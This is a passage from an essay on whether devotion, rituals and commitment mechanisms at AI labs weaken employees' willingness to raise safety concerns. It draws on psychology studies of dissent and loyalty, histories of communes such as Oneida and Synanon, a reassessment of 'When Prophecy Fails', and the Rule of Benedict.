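Gelfand assigned people to groups at random in the chanting study, so the quieter members cannot simply have been people who enjoy chanting and dislike arguments. This gives the study an advantage over reporting from inside a lab, because at a company that hires for devotion, nobody can easily separate the effect of a ceremony from the effect of choosing people who would like it. The chanted words also expressed no beliefs. If they still made people quieter, a ritual with a sensible message could do the same, although rituals that direct attention to a specific hazard may work differently.

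But the experiment measured people within minutes of a single chant, so it can't show whether the effect fades within hours or grows over years of repetition. Strangers in a laboratory probably find it easier to speak up because they have no careers at stake and no manager in the room, though their lack of shared trust may make it harder. Carrie Leana found that strangers held back more, which is a reason not to assume that long acquaintance makes the problem worse.

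Most of the practices reporters have described at AI labs aren't synchronous. OpenAI's "Feel the AGI" chant is the clearest example of one that is. An audience watching an effigy burn or listening to Dario Amodei for an hour is mostly still and silent, and in Mogan's experiment people who only watched others march felt less cohesive than those who marched in time. The experiments provide little evidence about interviews, speeches or shared vocabulary, which take up far more of an employee's time than any chant.

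For a lab that holds ceremonies, the experiments support the easy precaution of not asking a group to decide on a release straight after it has sung or chanted together, as it might at an offsite. Leaders could also have each person write down what they know before the discussion starts, so that an important fact reaches the group even if the person who knows it becomes reluctant to say it aloud. A company may also be able to help people feel closer without having them act in unison. In *Synchronous and anti-phase drumming elicit similar prosocial behavior ratings* (2024), people who drummed alternately gave ratings similar to those of people who drummed together. Gelfand's more outspoken groups had also chanted for six minutes, but each member used different words.

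## Whether loyal members speak up or protect the group

The people who chanted together in Gelfand's experiment were strangers who spent only a short time together. Employees of an AI lab may stay for years, and some come to see belonging to the company as part of who they are, which psychologists call identification. People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but sometimes the most committed members are also its most persistent critics.

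The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model in 2008 to explain both. In this model, a norm is whatever most members do or think. A member can compare it with another standard, such as a moral principle or an idea of what the group ought to be. Strongly identified members who find no serious gap will conform, because following the norm looks like the best way to help the group. Packer calls the experience of finding a gap normative conflict. What members do about it depends on how attached they are and what acting would cost them. Bükün (2021), in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, describes four responses:

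- Dissent: a strongly attached member challenges the norm in order to change it for the group's sake.
- Uneasy conformity: a strongly attached member sees the harm but goes along, because objecting would cost too much.
- Disengagement: a weakly attached member sees the harm, does not think it worth a fight, and drifts away.
- Personal dissent: a weakly attached member who cannot easily leave challenges the norm for their own benefit.

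Suppose two engineers notice that their team has started to dismiss odd test results. The one who loves the company argues for a change, and the other looks for a new job. If the model is right, devotion helps a lab by keeping people there to argue. But it helps in this way only if devoted engineers notice the problem. One who saw nothing wrong with the habit would follow it more faithfully than anyone.

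### Tests of the model

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reported four studies that supported the model. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and strongly identified members said they had spoken up for the group's benefit. This is weak evidence, since most people would like to remember their arguments that way. In two experiments, members thought about how a norm could harm either the group or individuals. Strongly identified members became willing to dissent only when they thought about harm to the group. Packer and Chasteen also used a simulated chat room, where students gave opinions they believed other students would see.

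Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, reports the size of the effect in a larger sample, which combined some data from one of these experiments with data from a similar one. He told 145 University of Toronto students either that 84% of their fellow students were fairly relaxed about plagiarism or that 84% favoured limits on free speech on campus. Each student then wrote arguments about how this majority view could harm either the university as a whole or individual students. Finally, they rated how willing they were to oppose it publicly, for example by giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

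Packer measured identification and willingness to dissent on scales from 1 to 6. Among students who had written about harm to the university, each extra point of identification went with 0.31 more points of willingness to dissent. Among those who had written about harm to individuals, it went with 0.15 fewer points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model's main prediction is that these two slopes differ, and the difference of 0.46 was statistically significant.

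However, Packer asked the students to think of ways the majority view could do harm. The result therefore shows what loyal people do once they have thought of a harm, but it doesn't show how often they would think of one unprompted. A lab could use this by asking staff, well before each release, to write down how the current plan might damage the company's purpose.

Saying you would give a speech is also easier than giving one. Packer acknowledges that the relative anonymity of a chat room may have made dissent seem less risky. An engineer who objects to a launch does so under her own name, to people who influence her pay.

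Packer also found that personality, as well as devotion, can lead people to dissent. Among students who were open to new ideas, the more conscientious were more willing to object, whether they had written about harm to the university or to individuals. This pattern did not detectably depend on how strongly they identified with the university. A company could therefore get more dissent by hiring curious and diligent people, who might respond to harms that a devoted colleague would overlook.

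Dahling and Gutworth (2017), in *Loyal rebels?*, applied the model to the workplace, where people can lose their jobs for dissenting. They studied constructive deviance, which is breaking an organization's rules or norms with the honest aim of helping it or the people it affects. In their example, a restaurant employee accepts an expired gift certificate to avoid losing a valued customer. Accepting it for a bigger tip would be destructive deviance.

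The results supported the model. Among students with jobs, stronger identification went with more constructive deviance only if they also saw a conflict between the organization's rules and a better standard. Among working adults, this link appeared only if the conflict caused them psychological discomfort. But breaking rules for the organization's good differs from warning about a danger. An engineer may also skip a slow safety check because she believes that saving an important launch helps the organization.

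### Whether devoted members see the harm

Bükün's thesis gives some reason to doubt that devoted staff will see the harm. He surveyed 362 employees of Middle East Technical University in Ankara, using Dahling and Gutworth's measure of normative conflict. Those who identified more strongly with the university saw less conflict between its rules and a better standard, with a correlation of −0.24. Loyalty may make people less critical, or people who discover bad rules may become less loyal. Either would be a problem for a lab, because the people most willing to fight for change would be less likely to think the lab needed it.

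Bükün also failed to reproduce Packer's main result. Strongly identified employees said they were more willing to resist harmful practices, but this link was weaker among those who saw a lot of normative conflict, the opposite of what the model predicts. On seven-point scales, each extra point of identification went with 0.26 more points of resistance when conflict was low and 0.07 more when it was high. His measure of resistance may partly explain this. One item asked whether employees would avoid behaviour that could bring the university bad publicity, and employees could agree with that to protect its image.

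Loyalty may make people more alert to dangers from outside their group. Tang (2018) found that students who were loyal to their university's basketball team saw more harm in a rival team's hostile actions than other students did. The equivalent at an AI lab would be staff who spot recklessness at a competitor more readily than at their own lab.

Trust in a good leader could also hide a problem. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* proposes that ethical leaders reduce normative conflict in two ways. They listen to staff and improve the rules, which leaves less to object to. They also persuade staff that the rules are legitimate, which could make a bad rule harder to recognize. An outsider who found little dissent under such a leader would not know which had happened.

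Whether loyal members speak up may also depend on how abstractly they think about the decision. Packer, Fujita and Chasteen (2013), in *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, argue that strongly identified members are torn between keeping the group stable now and improving it in the long run. In two experiments, they encouraged some participants to think more abstractly, which tends to favour long-term goals. Among those participants, strong identifiers were more willing to dissent than weak ones. A meeting on the eve of a launch, full of schedules and small fixes, probably encourages concrete, short-term thinking instead.

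To speak up out of loyalty, a member also has to see the harm as harm to the group. Packer's strong identifiers did not become more willing to dissent when they thought about harm to individuals, even though those individuals were fellow students. Many of the dangers of AI would fall on people who have no connection with the company. A flaw that helps criminals defraud strangers, for example, may not reduce a lab's revenue. An employee who identifies with the company has a loyal reason to object only if she believes that protecting those strangers is part of the company's purpose, or that a scandal would damage it. If she is worried only about a scandal, she could also try to prevent one by keeping the flaw secret.

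### Wrongdoing for the organization's benefit

When a loyal employee chooses secrecy, researchers call it unethical pro-organizational behaviour, which is action that is meant to help an organization or its members but violates society's basic standards of conduct. Examples include falsifying a report to get a product to market and withholding important information from a customer to make a sale. *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Payne, 2023) reviews the research, much of which follows a 2010 paper by Elizabeth Umphress and colleagues.

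Umphress and colleagues found that strong identification with an organization predicted unethical pro-organizational behaviour only among employees who also believed in returning favours. On Payne's reading, these employees expected the organization to reward them. Later researchers mostly found a small direct link between identification and the behaviour. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples totalling 8,861 people and estimated the correlation at 0.188. The true average probably lies between about 0.13 and 0.25.

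Squaring 0.188 gives about 0.035, so identification accounts for roughly 3.5% of the variation in this behaviour. If a workforce were split in half by identification, and both traits followed a bell curve, about 56% of the more identified half would be above the median for unethical behaviour, compared with 44% of the less identified half. That difference is too small for a manager to pick out wrongdoers by their level of identification, but a small increase in willingness to slant a safety report could still matter at a company where one report may decide a release.

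Payne's own study of professional workers casts doubt on even this modest link. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), a meta-analysis, also challenges the idea that people act unethically for their employer mainly out of devotion. Such behaviour had an average correlation of 0.33 with traits and attitudes linked to self-interest, and only 0.09 with those linked to a wish to help the employer. People who break the rules for the company may often be hoping for a promotion or protecting their own shares. This gives some support to Anthropic's attempts to screen out applicants who mainly want money, provided the screening works.

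Psychologists call the reasoning that lets people act against their own standards without feeling bad "moral disengagement". Payne gives the example of an employee who misrepresents a product's safety risks to a customer. The employee may decide that the new business matters more than full honesty, call the omission "selectively communicating", or point out that competitors mislead customers more. The comparison with competitors is easy to make in AI, where some companies' safety frameworks already measure risk against what rivals are doing.

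Competition also seems to make loyal members more likely to protect the group. Payne reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2016 that the link between identification and unethical pro-organizational behaviour was stronger when organizations competed more intensely, which they attributed to employees' fear for the organization's survival. Packer's *On not airing our dirty laundry* reports that strongly identified members criticize their own group less when the context involves another group. AI labs compete hard and describe the race as having enormous stakes, so they often have the conditions that make loyal employees less critical and more willing to excuse wrongdoing.

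### Reporting a colleague

Some people go beyond identifying with a group and feel a visceral oneness with it. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues call this identity fusion. Fused people keep a strong sense of themselves but feel that the group's fate is their own. Researchers often measure fusion by showing people pictures of a small circle for themselves and a large circle for the group, and asking which degree of overlap fits best. People who choose complete overlap are unusually willing to say that they would fight or die for the group.

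In *Tribalism Can Corrupt* (2019), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Meredith Galaif and Swann found that strongly fused people could be more inclined to protect a wrongdoer in their own group, apparently to spare the group's reputation. This is the opposite of the loyal dissent that Packer described. The two findings are compatible if members think of different harms. They have a reason to report misconduct they believe is hurting the group, but a reason to hide it if they believe exposure would hurt the group more. However, most research on fusion concerns countries, religions and similar groups rather than employers, so it may not apply to an AI company.

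Whistleblowing, or reporting wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it, often sets fairness against loyalty. In experiments published in 2013, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who had been asked to write about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than those asked to write about loyalty. In 2019 the same researchers analysed survey data from US federal employees and found that moral concerns helped predict who had reported misconduct, even after accounting for features of their workplaces. Employees who gave more weight to fairness relative to loyalty were more likely to have reported it. Unlike the experiments, the federal data concern real decisions. But employees who reported a colleague may have come to value fairness more afterwards, to make sense of what they had done.

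Speaking up achieves little if managers ignore it, and they may listen more to people whose loyalty they do not doubt. Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, surveyed 455 cadets at a military institute in South Korea that officially encourages suggestions and criticism. Other cadets rated how often each cadet spoke up, and supervising officers rated each cadet's performance. Cadets who identified more with the institute spoke up more (standardized coefficient 0.28). Speaking up was associated with better performance ratings among cadets who identified strongly with the institute, but not detectably among those who identified weakly.

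Jung and Choi warn that this does not prove the loyal cadets had better ideas. Officers may have trusted them more, or liked how they put things. If managers at an AI lab respond the same way, they will give less weight to a warning from a sceptical contractor than to the same warning from an enthusiast, although the contractor may be better placed to see a mistake the enthusiasts share. The cadets' suggestions also covered all kinds of improvements to cadet life, and most were probably easier to hear than a request to cancel a launch.

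Dissenters may think of themselves as loyal even when their colleagues do not. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) studied 89 Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election, along with 340 Republicans who supported Donald Trump and 294 Democrats. On a six-point scale, the dissenters rated their own loyalty to the party about 2.3 points higher than Trump's supporters rated it. Trump's supporters felt no warmer towards the dissenters than towards Democrats. Voting for the other side is much more drastic than objecting to a product launch, so most employees would probably face milder reactions. Still, colleagues may not share a safety researcher's view that her objection serves the company.

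Rothgerber (2014), in *Evaluation of Ingroup Disloyalty Within a MultiGroup Context*, suggests that small groups, groups organized around a moral cause, and groups that demand sacrifice will react most negatively to disloyalty. A young AI lab with a mission and a pledge to give away equity has all of these features. As it grows, it depends less on any one member, but it may keep its cause and continue to demand sacrifice.

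### Devotion to a leader, an organization or a standard

Loyal rule-breaking and unethical pro-organizational behaviour can look the same to the employee, because both involve breaking a rule or norm for the organization's good. Researchers distinguish them using hypernorms, broad standards that most people inside and outside the organization would accept, such as a profession's code of ethics. Dahling and Gutworth give the example of a psychologist who breaks her workplace's rules to keep clients' information private, as her profession's code requires. Her commitment to the code lets her judge her employer by it, whereas an employee who cares only about the employer has no basis for recognizing when its interests conflict with the code.

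Devotion to a standard looks safest on that reasoning partly because constructive deviance is defined as conforming to hypernorms and unethical pro-organizational behaviour as violating them. Few studies directly address whether people who are devoted to a standard actually behave better.

The essay experiments by Waytz and colleagues come closest to testing whether loyalty keeps people from speaking up. They assigned people to write about either a principle or loyalty, so the difference in willingness to report probably came from the essay topic rather than from people's characters. But writing an essay brings an idea to mind for a few minutes, which is very different from years of devotion.

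Jung and Choi partly tested whether ties to a leader or to an organization better predict speaking up, because they measured cadets' ties to both and analysed them together. Identification with the institute predicted speaking up, and a good relationship with the commander did not. But they measured that relationship by mutual trust and support, which a cadet can share with a commander without being devoted to him. Their study is even weaker evidence about a chief executive whom employees mostly know from his talks.

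Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, combined data from 20,957 people. Employees who identified with their organization or their supervisors were more likely to do wrong on the organization's behalf. Those with a strong moral identity, who saw being moral as central to who they were, were less likely to. This pattern suggests that commitment to a standard may restrain people in a way that attachment to a leader or an employer does not. However, moral identity is a personal trait, and the correlations do not show what would happen if a company deliberately encouraged one kind of devotion instead of another.

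Luan and colleagues also found that ethical leadership had two opposing effects on unethical pro-organizational behaviour. It reduced the behaviour by making employees less likely to excuse wrongdoing to themselves, but increased it by improving their relationship with the leader. Someone who feels grateful to an admirable boss may be tempted to repay him by hiding bad news. A chief executive who wants honest warnings therefore has to persuade staff that reporting bad news is the better way to repay him.

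Loustau and Young suggest that Harris's Republican supporters may have separated loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the party, but they did not measure this. They did measure whether people thought these dissenters were putting country before party. Six weeks before the election, Republicans on both sides felt warmer towards dissenters they saw as putting country first. One week before, both sides felt colder towards dissenters they saw that way, and each side now saw itself as putting party first. Even the dissenters, who had a standard above the party, ranked it lower when the election was near. Anthropic asks job candidates about giving up its AI ambitions for safety to try to find people who would keep such a standard, but candidates answer months or years before any launch that might test them.

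## What communes show about commitment and judgment

A job candidate can say they would give up their shares for safety without having to give up anything. Communes, in which mostly unrelated people choose to live together for a shared purpose, have often asked for much more. Some have required members to hand over their property, stop drinking or live without sex. Americans have founded hundreds of communes with very different rules, so sociologists can compare how heavy demands affect a group over its whole life. Nobody can yet do that for AI companies.

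### Kanter's six mechanisms

Rosabeth Moss Kanter made the best-known comparison in a 1968 paper, *Commitment and Social Organization*, and a 1972 book, *Commitment and Community*. She studied 30 American communities founded between 1780 and 1860, and counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successful. She wanted to know how these nine got their members to want what the community needed from them.

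Kanter distinguished three kinds of commitment: to staying in the group, to its other members, and to its rules. A group builds each kind with two mechanisms, one that loosens a member's attachment to something else and one that ties the member to the group.

| Commitment to | Loosening other attachments | Tying the member to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | Sacrifice, such as giving up alcohol or sex | Investment, such as handing over property that a leaver may not recover |
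| The other members | Renunciation, such as limiting contact with outsiders | Communion, such as shared work, meals and ceremonies |
| The group's rules | Mortification, such as confession or public criticism | Transcendence, a sense that the group or its leader has a higher power or wisdom |

Kanter used "mortification" to mean practices that wear down a member's private identity until they judge themselves by the group's standards. In her 1968 paper, she called the counterpart to mortification "surrender" instead of "transcendence."

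In Kanter's sample, the communities that lasted generally used these mechanisms more than the ones that failed. But *Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker) reports that every community in the sample that reached 25 years was religious, so it is hard to separate the effect of the mechanisms from the effect of faith. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) summarizes objections by the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson. Kanter's method did not capture how strongly a community applied each mechanism, and it counted a community as celibate even if it was celibate for only part of its history. She also compared communities that lasted 25 years with those that didn't, without testing whether communities with more mechanisms lasted longer.

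AI labs use mild versions of several commitment mechanisms. A pledge to give away equity is a sacrifice, and shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early are an investment. Mortification and transcendence matter most for safety judgment. Through mortification, members learn to measure themselves by the group's standards. An engineer who has learned to do this will find it harder to conclude that her company's standards are wrong, and if the group uses mortification well, few members will question them.

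### Why a sacrifice keeps out free riders

A commune depends on shared labour, which attracts free riders, people who enjoy what others produce without doing their part. Costly signalling theory explains how requiring a sacrifice can keep them out. Suppose each year in a commune is worth one unit to any member. A believer expects to stay for 20 years, and a free rider expects to leave after one. If the commune demands a sacrifice worth three units, the believer still gains 17 units, but the free rider would lose two and doesn't join. Both would join if there were no sacrifice, and neither would if it were worth 25 units. The demand works only if the sacrifice is larger than what a free rider would gain from living there and smaller than what a believer would gain.

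In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis developed a model to explain how demanding a ritual must be to keep free riders out, and why they stay out even when members gain a great deal overall. The title refers to a strict Christian sect whose members hold their property in common. His model may also explain why some groups require private rituals. A private prayer can't signal anything to other members, so if it strengthens the group, it presumably does so by changing the person who prays.

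Anthropic's culture interview is a small demand on applicants by comparison. A demand that continued after hiring, such as giving up a large share of one's equity, would be a better filter for commitment. But even a perfect filter would only identify who is committed, and the people who give up the most may be completely wrong about what the group should do.

Nothing in the theory requires the sacrifice to be religious. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tests the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. Sosis and Bressler counted the restrictions and rituals each commune imposed, such as rules about food, dress, possessions and contact with outsiders. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many on average, and those that imposed more lasted longer. The study found no such relationship among secular communes.

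One explanation, which Sosis has favoured, is that religious members treat their requirements as sacred and so don't keep asking whether they are worthwhile. Members of a secular commune who give up meat to save money can work out whether they are saving any, and may argue about it. Sacrifices meant to strengthen an AI lab may likewise do little to bind staff who keep weighing them against their results. If staff stop weighing them because the mission has become sacred, the sacrifices may bind them very well, but the staff will have given up some of the questioning on which safety depends.

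*Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) offers similar evidence from 11 secular groups, including four American college fraternities. The fraternities demanded more of their members than the social clubs did, but their members did not trust one another significantly more. Trust was also no higher in the more demanding fraternities. The researchers suggested that secular groups lack the repeated rituals and supernatural beliefs that allow such demands to build trust in religious groups. With so few groups, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between demands and trust.

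### The evidence on survival

Older research suggests that religion greatly helps communes survive. Bader and colleagues report that a 1973 study by Karen and Edward Stephan followed 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't refute what they were promised. In their account, members of a secular commune expect a better life on earth and can see whether they are getting it.

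Bader and colleagues tested whether religion itself helped communes survive or whether religious communes had other advantages. They took communes from a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000. They established the fate of 454, of which 85 had disbanded. In a simple comparison, 86% of the religious communes survived, against 78% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for size, age, land ownership, leadership, location, shared meals, shared income and joining fees. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Neither joining fees nor shared income, the two most obvious financial demands, had a detectable effect.

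This is good evidence against a very large effect of religion on modern communes' survival over five years, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Missing data left only 233 communes in the analysis with controls. In that analysis, religious communes had an estimated 48% higher odds of surviving than similar secular ones, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. The religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion had helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect.

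The directory left out some of the strictest groups, including Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries. Bader and colleagues also excluded 96 communes they could not trace, because those communes might have moved or stopped wanting publicity. If all 96 had disbanded, the failure rate would have been 33% instead of 19%.

The nineteenth-century results and the modern ones may both be right. A Shaker who had given up property, marriage and outside friends would have found it much harder to leave than someone who shares a house with fellow vegetarians today. An AI researcher is closer to the modern case, because another company will usually hire them. Strict rules at one lab may therefore drive people out faster than they strengthen the commitment of those who stay.

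### Groups that last and judge badly

Even if heavy demands make groups last longer, they may not improve their members' judgment. The Harmony Society, a celibate German sect in Pennsylvania and Indiana, lasted from 1805 to 1905 and was among Kanter's successes. In 1831 its leader, George Rapp, welcomed an impostor who called himself Count de Leon and claimed a divine mission. The count quarrelled with Rapp, and about a third of the members left with him the next year. Kanter's data treat the society's long life as evidence for its commitment mechanisms and don't take Rapp's mistake into account.

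Survival is a particularly poor measure of success for an AI lab. A company whose founders say they would stop if the technology became too dangerous might one day have to abandon its main product, or even close. Closing would fail Kanter's test, though it could be the best safety decision the company ever made. Long-lived groups can still teach useful lessons, and the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) mentions how to keep a vision alive after the founders have gone. But a group can also keep following a vision that the evidence no longer supports.

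Rubin and colleagues instead asked 215 existing communities, usually through one representative each, how well they made decisions. Respondents rated 13 statements about matters such as whether the process was fair, involved everyone or excluded some voices. The researchers also counted how many of 11 commitment mechanisms, including vows, contracts and abstention, each community required of new members.

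The number of mechanisms had no detectable relationship with satisfaction. Communities with no leader, where members had equal say in decisions, scored about 0.9 points higher on the ten-point scale than communities with other structures. A policy of deciding by consensus made no detectable difference. Few of the communities demanded anything as severe as giving up all property, so the survey provides little evidence about extreme sacrifice.

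These ratings are more relevant to safety judgment than survival is, because they bear on whether people feel heard. But a spokesperson for a leaderless community may praise its process partly out of belief in equality, and a community can be satisfied with how it reached a bad decision. Rubin and colleagues' full model also explained only about 11% of the variation in satisfaction. Still, when staff feel that nobody listens, the result gives a lab some reason to look at who holds power before asking for more devotion.

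### Mutual criticism at Oneida

Some communes made criticism part of their routine, which shows more directly how committed people handle faults. The preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded the Oneida Community in upstate New York in 1848 and taught that people could become free of sin in this life. Members shared their property and practised "complex marriage", in which every man was considered the husband of every woman. They treated exclusive attachment to one partner as a failing.

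Noyes had encountered mutual criticism as a theology student, in a small society whose members took turns hearing their faults from the others. At Oneida, a committee or the whole community described a member's character while the member listened in silence. Many people asked for these sessions, which could include praise. Ordinary members gave criticism as well as received it, so the practice was not simply a way for superiors to scold subordinates. Members who fell ill even sent for a committee to criticize them, believing this would help cure them.

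The journalist Charles Nordhoff watched a session and described it in an 1875 book. A young man he called Charles sat looking pale while one person after another said he was proud, insincere or irreverent. Noyes spoke last. He said that Charles was about to become a father and had grown too fond of the woman carrying his child. Noyes had asked him what he thought he ought to do, and had agreed when Charles decided to keep away from her and let another man take his place. Noyes praised Charles for his self-sacrifice in doing so.

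Charles's critics were evidently good at noticing faults and saying so, which are the first two steps of safety judgment. But they measured him against Noyes's doctrine, and nobody in Nordhoff's account criticized the doctrine itself. A person who wondered whether complex marriage was cruel could hardly bring it up in a session where attachment to one partner was the fault being discussed. A company equivalent would be a feedback meeting where staff may say that a colleague works too slowly, but not that the launch schedule is unsafe.

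Some contemporaries said that Noyes submitted to criticism himself, though less often and less harshly than others, while other accounts treat him as exempt. Either way, mutual criticism did not end his rule. In the late 1870s younger members grew restless under his control of their relationships, and a faction around James Towner, a lawyer who had joined in 1874, challenged his authority. Noyes fled to Canada in June 1879, fearing arrest over the community's sexual practices. That August he proposed giving up complex marriage, and the community agreed. It became a joint-stock company in 1881, 33 years after its founding.

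Three decades of weekly talk about everyone's faults left the community's central practice in place. The members changed it, without violence, under pressure from the law and an organized opposition.

### The Game at Synanon

Synanon gave its members far more freedom to attack their superiors. Charles Dederich founded it in California in 1958 to treat drug addicts, and it grew into a commune and later declared itself a church. Kanter discussed it in her 1972 book. She divided the communes of her time into "retreat" and "service" communes, according to Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, and Synanon was a service commune. That makes it a closer comparison for a company with a mission than a retreat commune whose members mostly want to be left alone.

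In Synanon's central ritual, the Game, about a dozen people sat in a circle and verbally attacked one member at a time, often with shouting, ridicule and exaggeration. Players could say almost anything but could not use or threaten violence. Rank was not supposed to matter during the Game, so a kitchen worker could curse a manager for an hour and then return to work under the same manager. Admirers thought the Game kept people honest, and it may have done so for addicts who were used to lying.

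In principle players could attack Dederich too, and in the early years some did. By most later accounts he became harder to challenge. In 1973 he broke the rule against violence by pouring root beer over a woman's head during a Game. In 1977 he required the men to have vasectomies but exempted himself, and pregnant members were pressured to have abortions. Later that year he told couples to separate and take new partners. Former members have described the Game as one way of pressing people to comply. Those who objected to a policy could expect to become the next target.

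Some members went on to attack outsiders and people who had left. In October 1978, two of them put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a case against Synanon. It bit him, but he survived. Dederich pleaded no contest in 1980 to conspiring to commit murder. Synanon did not close until 1991, so it also lasted 33 years, well past Kanter's threshold.

The Game gave members permission to speak but no power to change decisions. A member could insult a manager's character, but Dederich still decided what Synanon did, and he could change the rules of the Game. Blunt talk between a lab's staff and executives is therefore poor evidence of good safety judgment unless someone can point to decisions it changed. A practice in which the whole group attacks one person at a time is also particularly dangerous for a lone dissenter, because the group can treat a warning about the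 plan as one more flaw in the person who gave it.

Oneida and Synanon show that a group can practise frequent, harsh and apparently sincere criticism for decades while leaving its most important assumptions uncriticized. Religious orders have faced the same problem with obedience to a superior, and some wrote rules for correcting the superior too. But two cases can't show that ritual criticism usually protects leaders. Oneida and Synanon are famous partly because they were strange and ended badly, and there are fewer books about groups that criticized themselves sensibly and dissolved peacefully.

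### What happened when prophecy failed

Yudkowsky drew on *When Prophecy Fails* for his argument that groups grow more extreme when their doubters leave. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter wrote the book about the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to these messages, flying saucers would rescue her followers before a flood devastated North America on December 21, 1954. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

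Festinger and his colleagues expected that committed believers who supported one another would respond to a failed prophecy by trying harder to win converts. The book reports that this happened. When no saucer came, Martin produced a message early on the 21st saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters began calling them. The story became a standard illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

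*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) challenges this account using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and magazines from the time. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, sent the prophecy to editors, and a magazine printed it in September. An observer noted before the failure that Martin saw her job until the cataclysm as gathering recruits. Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically.

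The observers also influenced what they were studying. Martin gave Riecken spiritual status as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead, who had just lost his job over his beliefs, replied that he had given up almost everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

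Laughead's remark is the clearest statement in these cases of how sacrifice might distort judgment. He had given up so much for his belief that abandoning it would have made the loss pointless. But he was speaking to a researcher whom the group revered and who was asking for reassurance, so we can't tell from the remark how he would have reasoned on his own. Kelly found no sign that he later promoted the prophecy, although he went on believing in messages from space.

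Kelly's strongest charge, that the psychologists knew their main claims were false, is harder to establish than the errors themselves because it depends on what they were thinking. He also uses a strict test for whether the belief survived, counting only faith in the flood prophecy and in the new explanation, which became known as the Christmas message. The Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955, on the word of a different psychic, and Martin spent the rest of her life channelling extraterrestrials. Someone interested in the group's general belief in contact with extraterrestrials could say that it survived very well. Still, there is strong evidence that the group recruited before the prophecy failed and fell apart soon after, which removes most of the support for the book's claim about recruitment.

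Later studies had already given reason to doubt that claim. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that did not seek converts after its predicted apocalypse failed to occur, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses who recruited less after failed predictions. He argues elsewhere that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive such failures, because groups that collapse at once leave little to study. The same bias could affect histories of communes.

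In *debunking when prophecy fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter noted the irony that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then tried to persuade the world that it had come true, which is roughly what their theory expected of Martin. The comparison doesn't make the book reliable evidence about her group, but it is a reminder that people can defend a failed prediction without chants, vows or a prophet, perhaps with only a professional reputation at stake.

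Martin's group also misread evidence, a mistake that is easier to repeat in an office. Several strangers arrived within a few weeks, some with stories of dreams or mystical experiences, and Martin took them as independent confirmation, but they were observers from the same research project. An AI lab that hears the same reassuring view from its staff, investors and outside advisers should check whether they all got it from one source.

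Martin's later handling of the prophecy may be the more useful warning for a company that relies on forecasts. She moved away, took the name Sister Thedra and gained new students. Kelly found neither a defence of the flood prediction nor an explanation of its failure in 24 volumes of Martin's collected teachings. Martin's later followers wrote that they understood very little of what had happened in those years. They could not learn from a mistake they had never heard about, and had no reason to ask for a better record before believing the next message.

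## How religious orders combine obedience with correction

When Dorothy Martin's prophecy failed, she could write a new message, and her followers had no higher text to hold her to. Members of a Catholic religious order vow to obey a superior, but the order's written rule binds the superior too. Several orders have also added procedures for finding out when a superior is wrong. Some of these procedures are more than 800 years old, so historians know a good deal about how they worked and where they failed.

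### Calling the whole house to counsel

Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule for monks in the early sixth century. In its third chapter, translated in CCEL's *Of Calling the Brethren for Counsel*, he explains how an abbot, the head of a monastery, must decide "weighty matters". The abbot calls the whole community together, explains the question and hears the monks' views, then thinks the matter over alone and does what he judges best. On lesser business he need consult only the senior monks.

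Benedict wanted everyone present because "the Lord often revealeth to the younger what is best". Though he doesn't mention it, this also spares a young monk with a doubt from having to decide whether to interrupt his elders, because the abbot has already asked him. In Gelfand's chanting experiment, by contrast, the informed member had to volunteer the information.

The chapter gives the monks no power to decide, and it limits how they may disagree. They must offer advice humbly and not defend it stubbornly, and a monk who argues insolently with the abbot faces punishment. Benedict doesn't say who decides whether a matter is important enough to bring to all the monks. But he forbids the abbot, like everyone else, to depart from the Rule, and warns him that he will answer to God for his decisions. A monk can therefore object that a plan breaks the Rule without setting his own opinion against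 the abbot's.

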